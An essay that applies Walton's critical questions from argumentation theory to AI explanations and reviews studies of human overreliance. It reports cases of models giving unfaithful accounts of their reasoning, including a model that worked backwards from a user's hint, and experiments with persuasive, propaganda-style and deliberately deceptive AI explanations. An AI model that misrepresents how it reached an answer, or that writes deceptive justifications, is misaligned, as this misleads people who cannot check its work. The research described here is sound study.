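# Using critical questions from argumentation theory to judge persuasive AI explanations

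## Argumentation schemes, critical questions and AI explanations

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude usually give reasons for their answers. An AI explanation is the text a system gives to support its answer, whether or not that text accurately describes how the system reached it. The reader often knows less about the subject than the system does. Someone asking about a drug interaction or a clause in a lease may be unable to check the answer, but still has to decide whether the reasons are good enough to act on. How well the reasons are written is a poor guide, because language models also write detailed, confident reasons for wrong answers.

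Argumentation theory studies how people argue and what makes their arguments good or bad. Theorists have sorted everyday arguments into recurring patterns and drawn up, for each pattern, a short list of "critical questions" that test arguments of that kind. The best-known list is for appeals to expert opinion. Theorists developed these questions for arguments between humans, decades before today's language models. Whether the questions can help people decide when to accept an AI explanation depends partly on what such an explanation is, and it can be several things at once.

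### Three roles of an explanation

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes what researchers found inside one of the company's models as it added 36 and 59. The model ran computations in parallel. One estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

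That reply is a false account of how the model produced 95, but a good argument that 95 is correct. Anyone who can add can confirm that 6 and 9 make 15, the 1 carries over, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9, without knowing anything about the model. A reader who cannot or does not check the addition can only rely on the system as a source, so the reply's value to that reader depends on how often the system gets sums like this right.

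Each role can fail while the others succeed. Suppose the reply had left out the carried 1 and still ended in 95. The argument would be faulty, though the answer would be correct and the system might be very reliable at sums. Or suppose the system gets a third of its two-digit sums wrong. The mere fact that it gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59 would then be weak evidence for that answer, even if the working was flawless.

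All three can also fail together. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) retell a case in which a prompt gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. Tracing its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. The derivation was therefore a false account of how the model reached its answer, and its arithmetic was spurious. The system's word added no support for the answer, since it only repeated the user's suggestion.

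The checks differ accordingly. Testing the account takes tools for looking inside the model, or experiments that change the prompt and record what happens to the answer, and few readers can do either. Testing the argument takes knowledge of the subject. Testing the source takes a record of its past answers to similar questions. A reader who knows less than the system is badly placed to judge the account or the argument and so falls back on the system's word, perhaps without noticing. The text looks like an argument the reader has followed, but the reader is actually persuaded by confidence in whoever wrote it.

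### Faithful explanations and reasoning text

An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require it to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, though it need not list every internal calculation. A plausible explanation sounds reasonable to people but may not be accurate. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) credits this distinction to Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg.

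Many current models write out long reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is distinct from the justification that the model then shows the reader. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites earlier measurements suggesting that internal reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output.

Reasoning models can still fail to mention what influenced their answers. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues discuss, researchers put an answer in the prompt and checked whether the model acknowledged its influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Still, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that reasoning models are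 more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares what models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question. The step-by-step reasoning in these pairs of runs was highly similar, at 96% of the similarity between pairs that agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning showed a statistically significant change when its answer changed. If much the same reasoning can precede either answer, reading it gives little help in choosing between them.

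However, an explanation's faithfulness does not determine whether its answer is true. A model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately has given a faithful explanation of a wrong answer, while the story about carrying the 1 is unfaithful but still proves its answer. A reader who can check the argument hardly needs to know whether it is faithful to judge whether the answer is true. Faithfulness matters a good deal to engineers who want to predict what the model will do next, and it also matters to readers who cannot check the argument and treat the visible steps as a sign of careful work. Barez and colleagues see a danger in the latter case, because people judge a model trustworthy when its reasoning appears to be visible.

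### Bear tracks and the questions they raise

Argumentation theory deals mainly with explanations in their role as arguments, and a case with no expert and no machine in it shows how. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002) has two hikers, Helen and Bob, on a trail in Banff. Bob points out some tracks that look like a bear's and concludes that a bear must have passed. His reasoning fits a pattern that the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton set out under the name "argument from sign":

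- **Premise:** A, the sign, is true in this situation. (There are bear-like tracks on the trail.)
- **Premise:** In situations of this kind, the truth of A generally indicates that B is true. (Tracks like these generally mean a bear.)
- **Conclusion:** B is true in this situation. (A bear passed this way.)

An argumentation scheme is a recurring pattern of everyday argument, like this one, with named premises and a conclusion. An argument from a falling barometer to a coming storm follows the same scheme as the argument from the tracks to the bear.

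Bob has not proved that a bear came by, because tricksters could have planted the tracks. But with no evidence of trickery, it is reasonable to conclude for now that one did, and to walk on with care. His argument is defeasible, meaning that it gives reason to accept its conclusion until new information defeats it. In a deductively valid argument, by contrast, if the premises are true then the conclusion must be true, whatever else turns up.

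A critical question tests one way in which an argument of a given scheme can fail. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) reproduces Walton's two critical questions for argument from sign: how strongly does the sign correlate with what it signifies, and would some other event account for the sign more reliably?

Suppose Helen asks whether somebody might have faked the tracks. On Walton's account, Bob's argument loses its force until he answers her successfully. He has the burden of proof, the duty to support a claim or lose the right to have others accept it. He might restore the argument's force by showing her that the tracks run for half a mile through soft mud with no boot prints beside them. If he has no answer, Helen has lost one reason for thinking that a bear passed, but there could still be bears on the trail, so she would be wise to stay alert.

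The 1998 paper was written by an admirer of Walton's project, but it raises some objections. Walton describes arguments of this type as inherently tentative, and the paper objects that some of them are very strong. For example, if Ann has promised to return Bob's book on Monday, and nothing unusual intervenes, then she ought to return it on Monday. Calling an argument "defeasible" therefore means that new information could in principle defeat it, not that the argument is weak.

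The paper also asks where the critical questions come from and how anyone can tell when a list of them is complete. In the book under review, Walton gives a list for each scheme without addressing this. The gap matters more for AI than for tracks and barometers, because people have long experience of how those mislead and can notice when a list leaves something out. They have had far less time to learn how language models go wrong, so a list of questions designed for human speakers may miss something important without anyone noticing.

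### From fallacy to scheme

Logic textbooks used to count the appeal to authority as a fallacy, since a claim is not true just because an important person makes it. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher C. L. Hamblin challenged the idea that arguments traditionally listed as fallacies are always fallacious. Walton later argued that many of them are often reasonable and go wrong only when people misuse them. In his view, an expert's opinion carries some weight but stays open to questioning. Experts are often wrong, as the 2002 paper remarks, yet most people find it hard to challenge one, partly because doing so verges on rudeness. A ready-made list of critical questions helps someone who has a doubt but cannot think what to ask.

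The format goes back to Arthur Hastings, who attached critical questions to common patterns of argument in a doctoral thesis of the early 1960s. Walton's 1996 book used it for twenty-five schemes according to the 2002 paper, or about thirty according to the 1998 one. A later catalogue by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno has about sixty. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' decisions auditable, takes its questions from that catalogue and describes them as "pre-packaged cross-examination". The scheme for expert opinion has six critical questions, including ones about the expert's field, honesty and evidence.

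A reader who cannot check a language model's answer is in much the same position as one who cannot check a doctor's or a surveyor's, so the critical questions for expert opinion are a sensible place to start. The analogy may fail on closer inspection, because these questions assume that the source is someone with a field of competence and a character.

### Reliance, and what the law asks of overseers

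Testing whether questioning helps requires looking at what people do with the answers they get. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers on the subject and distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behaviour of following the AI's answer in one's own decision. People may have to rely on a system they distrust. Overreliance is following the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives a common, broader definition of overreliance that also covers undesirable delegation to a system.

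A reader can score well while relying far too much on AI. Suppose a system answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. A reader who accepts every answer will be right 90 times, which may well be better than they would do alone, but will also follow all ten wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance, because the reader is merely complying. The reader lacks discrimination, which is measured by how much more often a person follows right AI answers than wrong ones, and the difference here is zero because the reader follows them all.

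The same measure applies to critical questions. If they only make people warier of every answer, overreliance will fall, underreliance will rise, and discrimination between right and wrong answers may not change. To be useful, the questions have to raise more doubt about wrong answers than about right ones.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, addresses overreliance under the name "automation bias". Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people who oversee such a system must receive it in a form that lets them, "as appropriate and proportionate", interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware that they may tend to rely on it automatically or too much.

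As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July after delays in preparing technical standards. Under the amendment, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI under the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

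The duty also requires only awareness of a tendency, and an overseer can be aware of automation bias in general without knowing which particular recommendations to doubt. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act places the duty on providers, does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias, and will be hard to enforce on this point.

In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) propose questions to support the oversight that Article 14 requires. They argue that more explanation will not necessarily support it, since experiments have found that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. Their questions draw on Socratic teaching instead of argumentation schemes. For example, they prompt a doctor to ask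 whether a factor that the system emphasised is relevant to the case. Fischer and colleagues discussed the list with two medical and three educational researchers, who saw promise in it, but left the question of whether it changes people's decisions to later work.

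## How persuasive explanations change people's reliance on AI

An explanation can make people follow an AI system more often without making their decisions any better, and some simple arithmetic shows how. Take a choice between two options, such as whether a student will pass or fail a class. An AI system gives its answer and a person decides whether to follow it. Let p be the probability that the AI is right, a the probability that the person follows it when it is right, and b the probability that the person follows it when it is wrong. The person can end up correct by following a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one, so:

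accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

In these terms overreliance is b, underreliance is 1 − a, and discrimination is a − b.

Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.68. Now the system adds a paragraph of reasons to each answer, and people follow 86% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is still 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.26 = 0.68. Overall reliance has risen from 74% to about 82%, but discrimination, the difference between the rates at which people follow right and wrong answers, has fallen from 20 points to 12.

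The changes cancel out because the AI gives seven right answers for every three wrong ones, so each extra point of a offsets 2.3 extra points of b. If the AI were right 90% of the time, each extra point of a would offset nine. The more accurate the AI is, the more overreliance can rise without lowering the accuracy score.

These people would also have done slightly better, scoring 70%, if they had followed every answer the AI gave. To beat the AI, a person has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. In the example, they reject more right answers than wrong ones, both before and after they see the explanations.

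### Plain reasons, persuasion and propaganda

An experiment from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities had results much like this example. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online and gave each 20 test cases. Half the participants judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, given details such as study time, absences and the parents' education. The other half judged whether a person in US census data earned more than a threshold equivalent to $108,000 a year today. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the predictions, which were right for roughly 67% to 69% of the student cases and 72% to 76% of the income cases.

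Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o, which had been given one of three instructions: simply explain the prediction, explain it in a persuasive style, or use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Given the last instruction, GPT-4o described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The explanations appeared word by word to encourage participants to read them. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

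The researchers predicted, in a preregistration, that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Neither prediction quite held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Reliance did, but only the neutral explanations clearly increased it compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. The increase for the mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and reliance declined with the propaganda, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The explanations also had no detectable effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. With 80 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect on accuracy.

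The remaining results carry less weight because they come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not registered beforehand. People who saw the prediction alone followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations made people worse at telling the two apart, because reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. People also took longest to decide after reading the propaganda, although timing began only once the full text had appeared.

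Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive, but the differences were not statistically significant. The share was 30.0% with the prediction alone, 31.2% with a neutral explanation, 22.5% with mild persuasion and 23.8% with propaganda.

The plainest text raised reliance most clearly, which is a little surprising. One neutral explanation for a student predicted to pass cited the student's study hours, good attendance and lack of failed classes. The participant could already see these facts in a table on the same screen, so the explanation added only an argument for reading them one way. AI systems usually give people this kind of calm, orderly argument. Marusich and colleagues later gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found a similar pattern of persuasive language, but they did not test the newer texts on people.

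### The earlier record

Designers had hoped that a bad explanation would alert people to a bad answer. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that just following the AI's answers would not raise accuracy.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier results. Showing people explanations did not improve their performance more than showing the AI's prediction alone. With explanations, people followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. On questions the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have done without the AI.

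Reviews of the wider literature have reached similar conclusions. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations often did not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Because these results are averages, explanations may still help a good deal on some tasks.

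### Where explanations helped: law-school logic questions

One such task came from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten difficult logic questions each, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. They picked questions on which the model was right six times and wrong four times. Each group of 20 students saw a different kind of support:

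| What students saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Prediction and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and the model's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

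These questions had four options, so people could reject a wrong answer and still not choose the right one. The recovery rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the correct one, therefore takes the place of (1 − b) in the formula. For students who saw the model's explanations, accuracy was 0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475, or about 72.5%. They were the only group whose accuracy exceeded the model's 60%.

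Explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Students who saw only the prediction rejected more than a third of the right answers, so there was a lot of underreliance to reduce. Even with explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

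The study is small, and all its participants had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, which may be a copying error. But the accuracy advantage was large and held against each of the other three groups.

The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out which panel of shapes completes a grid. Among 100 students, those without help got 24.6% right, and those with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's predicted answer made no significant difference. Students who read model-written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, but this difference was not significant either.

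In a separate study, 27 students solved each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either text or a heatmap. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). The explanation did raise their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas the answer had barely changed it.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one. A sentence can point to the step where an argument fails, but readers have to turn a sentence about a grid of shapes back into a picture before they can use it.

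The researchers also gave the models different instructions. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options and how it related to the argument. For the puzzles, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain its choice of the best option. The LSAT explanations may have helped students compare the answers, while puzzle solvers saw a case for only one. Since the model, the task and the explanations changed together, the experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

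### Explanations written to support a wrong answer

The wrong answers in these experiments were the models' ordinary mistakes, but in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) deliberately had a model argue for wrong answers. In their experiment, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. About half the feedback was wrong. One group saw only a true or false label, while the other also saw reasons that GPT-3 had written to support the label.

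According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive-health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation for calling the headline false was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The explanation for calling it true was false but more detailed, describing a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh.

Wrong labels on headlines misled people even without an explanation, and adding an explanation had a smaller further effect. In a regression on the five-point belief ratings, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

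The finding in the title, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, comes from a comparison the researchers had not preregistered. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may explain it. It could also be partly due to measuring the size of the change in rating, because someone who already leans towards the truth has less room to move towards it than away from it.

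Two features of the materials also limit the result. The researchers selected the explanations that best fitted the headlines and checked them by hand, so the experiment shows the effect that well-chosen deceptions can have, rather than the effect of a typical model error. The checking also had lapses. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also covers trivia and lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Flight recorders are bright orange, a fact correctly stated in the explanation marked deceptive. The headline results do not include the trivia items.

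The preprint reports a more encouraging result about logically invalid explanations, meaning those that could be true without making the label true. For instance, a broadcaster's support for a politician does not establish that the broadcaster plans to expand. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations produced less belief than valid ones. The difference for true headlines was not significant.

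Some readers evidently notice when reasons do not support a conclusion, even if they cannot check the facts, but this does not protect them against a valid argument from invented facts. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected, and those who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

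### Length and confident tone

The way a model's text is presented may be one cause of the extra reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* identifies citations, structured responses and assertive phrasing as features that make a model's writing resemble an expert's, and warns that people may mistake this polish for reliability.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, tested how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. Good judgement here means calibration, so about 90% of the answers that someone rates as 90% likely to be right should be right. People who read the models' standard explanations were much worse calibrated than the models' own internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

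Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct.

They cannot be the whole cause of reliance, though. The three kinds of explanation that Marusich and colleagues used were fairly similar in length and reading level, and participants relied no more on the most emphatic kind than on the plainest. Confidence in an answer also does not always match the decision to follow it, as the students solving visual puzzles showed.

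### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that overreliance arises when people decide that checking an answer isn't worth the effort. Someone who receives an AI answer can accept it with almost no effort, work the problem out alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer unchecked. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

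The researchers tested the idea in five maze studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time named one of them. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In small mazes, the highlighting made no difference to overreliance, since people could easily find the exit themselves. In medium mazes, any benefit was too small to detect. In the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, the highlighted route reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy.

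Other participants got the same route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". These took far more work to use than the highlighted route because people had to trace them through the maze step by step. Exploratory analyses found no difference in overreliance between people who had the written directions and people who had only the prediction, whatever the size of the maze.

The researchers also tried making errors obvious by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. When the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, people followed fewer wrong answers, which suggests that overreliance is not a fixed habit of mind. Interventions that ask people questions before they decide are also meant to get them to check the AI's answer, by prompting that effort directly.

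How hard an explanation is to check helps explain much of the other evidence. An LSAT student has the whole argument on the page and can compare each sentence of an explanation with it. Someone predicting whether a student will pass can't check the AI's reasoning this way, because the facts in the table leave the outcome uncertain, so the explanation can only change how much weight those facts seem to deserve. A reader of news headlines would have to look elsewhere to find out whether a bus tour was really planned. Explanations help when they direct readers to something that is easy to check and a wrong answer leaves a visible flaw there.

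This grouping of the results was made after the fact, since only the maze studies were designed to vary the effort of checking. One result also doesn't fit it well. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations failed in the study by Bansal's team because reading one took about as much effort as answering a reading-comprehension question. But Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit on LSAT questions, which Bansal's team had also used. Harder questions and comments on every option might account for the difference, but no experiment has tested this.

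The mazes also gave readers an unusual advantage, because every wrong answer came with a broken route. A fluent paragraph supporting a wrong answer may contain no such break, and may leave out whatever actually produced the answer.

### Evidence alongside the explanation

Another way to make checking easier is to put the evidence next to the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which a language model listed its sources as links. Overreliance was lower with the links, although people clicked on them only 22% to 28% of the time.

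Warren and colleagues let participants read the evidence without leaving the page. They gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened with a click. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI called this false, with 31% certainty. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

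A third of the participants got only a restatement of the verdict and score, with no real explanation. Another third got an explanation that used the evidence to justify the verdict, and the rest got one that described what made the AI more or less certain. Across all three groups, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly affect either rate, so explanations did not increase overreliance here. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, was 37 points both with the verdict explanations and with no explanation, and 39 points with the explanations of uncertainty. The evidence may have helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but every group could open it, so the study cannot show how they would have done without it.

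People read less when they were given an explanation. They opened every document 83% of the time without one, compared with 57% with verdict explanations and 55% with explanations of uncertainty. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, though these correlations were small.

Reading less may simply have been efficient, since the explanations drew on the relevant passages and people's decisions were no worse. Some participants used the explanation and evidence together, and one reported that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". But the researchers had checked and lightly edited every explanation before participants saw it, and the documents were short. If an explanation quoted its evidence selectively, people who skipped the documents because the explanation seemed sufficient would be the most likely to miss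 it.

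## The argument from expert opinion and its six critical questions

People who accept an explanation without opening the documents behind it are trusting its source, much as museums do when they ask specialists whether a statue is ancient.

In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum in California paid seven million dollars for a kouros, a statue of a standing youth in the style of ancient Greece. Experts came to doubt that it was ancient, and the museum eventually labelled it "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery". Stanley Margolis, a geology professor, found evidence in its favour. Magnesium had leached out of the statue's surface, and he concluded that this could only have happened over many centuries. Someone who knew no geology could not check this and had to decide whether to believe him.

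Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, uses the statue to show how to evaluate an argument from expert opinion. This scheme infers that a claim is true because an expert in the field asserts it:

- **Premise:** Source E is an expert in subject domain S containing proposition A. (Margolis is an expert in geology, which covers how marble changes with age.)
- **Premise:** E asserts that A is true. (Margolis says that the surface took centuries to form.)
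- **Conclusion:** A is true. (The surface took centuries to form.)

The conclusion of Walton's first version, from 1989, was only that A "may plausibly be taken to be true". The later wording drops the hedge, but Walton still treats the argument as defeasible. Another version adds the premise that if an expert in the field asserts A, then A is true. This gives the argument a deductive form, but the added premise is a generalization that allows exceptions.

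### The six questions

Walton drew up the critical questions by studying fallacious appeals to experts and working out where each went wrong. The wording below comes from his 1997 book on the subject.

The expertise question is "How credible is E as an expert source?" In 1989 Walton had asked both whether the person is really an expert, as opposed to a celebrity, and how much authority the person has. Nobody can check this when told only that "experts agree." American courts once judged expertise by whether the person had succeeded in a relevant occupation. Godden and Walton (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, cite the objection that this test cannot distinguish astrophysics from astrology, since the market rewards wishful thinking as well as knowledge.

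A real expert may make a claim outside their own field, so the field question is "Is E an expert in the field that A is in?" *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* borrows a textbook example in which Dr Bradshaw, a family physician, says that certain exotic atoms are the key to room-temperature nuclear fusion. Dr Bradshaw's medical training is no reason to believe a claim about nuclear physics.

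The opinion question, "What did E assert that implies A?", is for detecting misreporting. Norman Herz, another geologist, put the probability that the marble in the Getty's statue came from the Greek island of Thasos at 90%. Suppose a dealer told a buyer that, according to Herz, the statue was 90% likely to be ancient. Herz's finding doesn't imply that, because a modern forger could also have used marble from Thasos.

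The trustworthiness question is "Is E personally reliable as a source?" Its three sub-questions are whether the expert is biased, whether the expert is honest, and whether the expert is conscientious, meaning careful to collect enough information. James W. Johnston, chairman of the R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company, told the US Congress that smoking was not addictive. He presumably knew a good deal about tobacco, but admitting that smoking was addictive could have brought regulations that put his company out of business. *Visualization tools, argumentation schemes and expert opinion evidence in law* (Walton, 2007) describes a less blatant bias, in which paid expert witnesses select their evidence or shade their testimony to suit the side paying them.

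The consistency question is "Is A consistent with what other experts assert?" In 1923 an American appeals court refused to admit the results of an early blood-pressure lie detector because the theory behind the test had not gained general acceptance in its field. Godden and Walton point out that this standard can exclude a reliable method that is not yet generally accepted, and let in ideas that specialists have believed for years without examining them carefully.

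The final critical question, backup evidence, is "Is E's assertion based on evidence?" An expert may have looked into the matter or may just be giving an opinion. Margolis could point to the leached surface. In the 1990s, however, the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same kind of change in a laboratory, so a forger might have done it too.

The questions overlap with the scheme. The field question, for instance, more or less repeats the first premise. Bart Verheij, who works on formal models of argument, regards such questions as redundant because any argument needs acceptable premises. A programmer has good reason to remove the duplicate, but it does little harm to someone working through a checklist and may prompt a check they would otherwise have skipped.

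A more serious difficulty is that non-experts may be unable to answer the questions. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) argues that answering them requires a huge amount of knowledge, including how disciplines divide up their subject, what credentials are worth and what other specialists think. The paper discusses the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued that a layperson who checks one expert by consulting another has only added another expert to depend on. Hardwig made an exception for doubts about the expert as a person, such as whether the expert is lying or has an interest in the outcome.

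Other philosophers are more hopeful. Scott Brewer thinks that credentials are the most reliable guide for outsiders, although ranking them may require another expert. Alvin Goldman prefers track records, because even a technical field can produce results that outsiders can check. For example, someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse occurs on time.

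### Rebutters and undercutters

A bad answer to a critical question can undermine an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. The philosopher John Pollock illustrated this with an object that looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. If the observer then learns that a red light is shining on the object, its appearance no longer supports that conclusion, because red light can make a white object look red. But the object may well be red, since red objects also look red in red light.

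The news about the light is an undercutter, a reason to think that the premises do not support the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. A rebutter is a reason to think that the conclusion is false, as there would be if the observer carried the object into daylight and it looked white.

Like the red light, Kastner's experiment undercut an inference. It showed that a forger could have produced the leached surface, which weakened the inference from that surface to the statue's great age. But it gave no reason to think that a forger had produced it, since an ancient statue might have the same surface.

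Johnston's motive is also an undercutter. It removes a reason to believe what he said about smoking, but it takes medical evidence to show that he was wrong. Godden and Walton (2007) explain in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* that the consistency question can turn up both kinds of defeater. Other experts' disagreement casts doubt on this expert's reliability, and their opinions may also be good grounds for the opposite conclusion.

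Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, sorted by function the critical questions in the wider catalogue of schemes that Walton, Reed and Macagno published in 2008. Of roughly 168 questions, 64 are meant to find undercutters, 81 ask whether a premise is true or what justifies it, and only three are meant to find rebutters, which are direct reasons against the conclusion. Lumer found some questions difficult to assign, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. Someone who gets poor answers to these questions has usually lost a reason to believe the claim, but needs other evidence to conclude that it is false.

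### Does asking a question defeat the argument?

When Helen asked whether somebody had faked the bear tracks, her question alone suspended Bob's argument until he answered it. If the same rule applied to expert opinion, a patient could suspend a doctor's advice by asking whether the doctor was honest, then suspend it again by asking whether the doctor's answer was honest. But if a question had no effect until the asker brought evidence, an expert could decline to say what an opinion was based on without weakening the argument for it.

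Godden and Walton take up this puzzle in reply to Robert Pinto, who had challenged the older rule. Pinto thinks the person who doubts an argument has the burden of finding evidence against it, and that critical questions suggest where such evidence might be. In his example, someone who has chosen a way to reach a goal is asked whether there are other ways. The person can reply, "Those are all I can think of. Can you think of any others?" This answers the question without adding any evidence, and the doubter now has to produce an alternative.

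Godden and Walton accept that questions often work like this, but they think it depends on how somebody asks. If the questioner is only probing, the arguer has to answer, though a brief answer may be enough. A question can also be an implied objection. "Isn't there a much cheaper way?" implies that there is one, and the questioner has to support that claim. In both cases, once the arguer has replied, the questioner has to show that the reply is not good enough.

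This fits ordinary conversation, but it makes the burden of proof depend on the asker's tone and intention, which software cannot easily represent. The computer scientist Chris Reed had run into this problem in 2001, when he asked Walton whether critical questions could appear as statements in an argument diagram. Walton replied that he could not see how, since some questions defeat an argument just by being asked and others need supporting evidence.

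One proposal was to turn all six questions into extra premises of the scheme. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* writes out such a version, with premises such as that E is personally reliable and that A agrees with what other experts assert. The scheme then includes everything the questions ask about, but if all of these are ordinary premises, the arguer has to establish every one of them, including the expert's personal reliability, before the argument has any force.

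### How Carneades divides the questions

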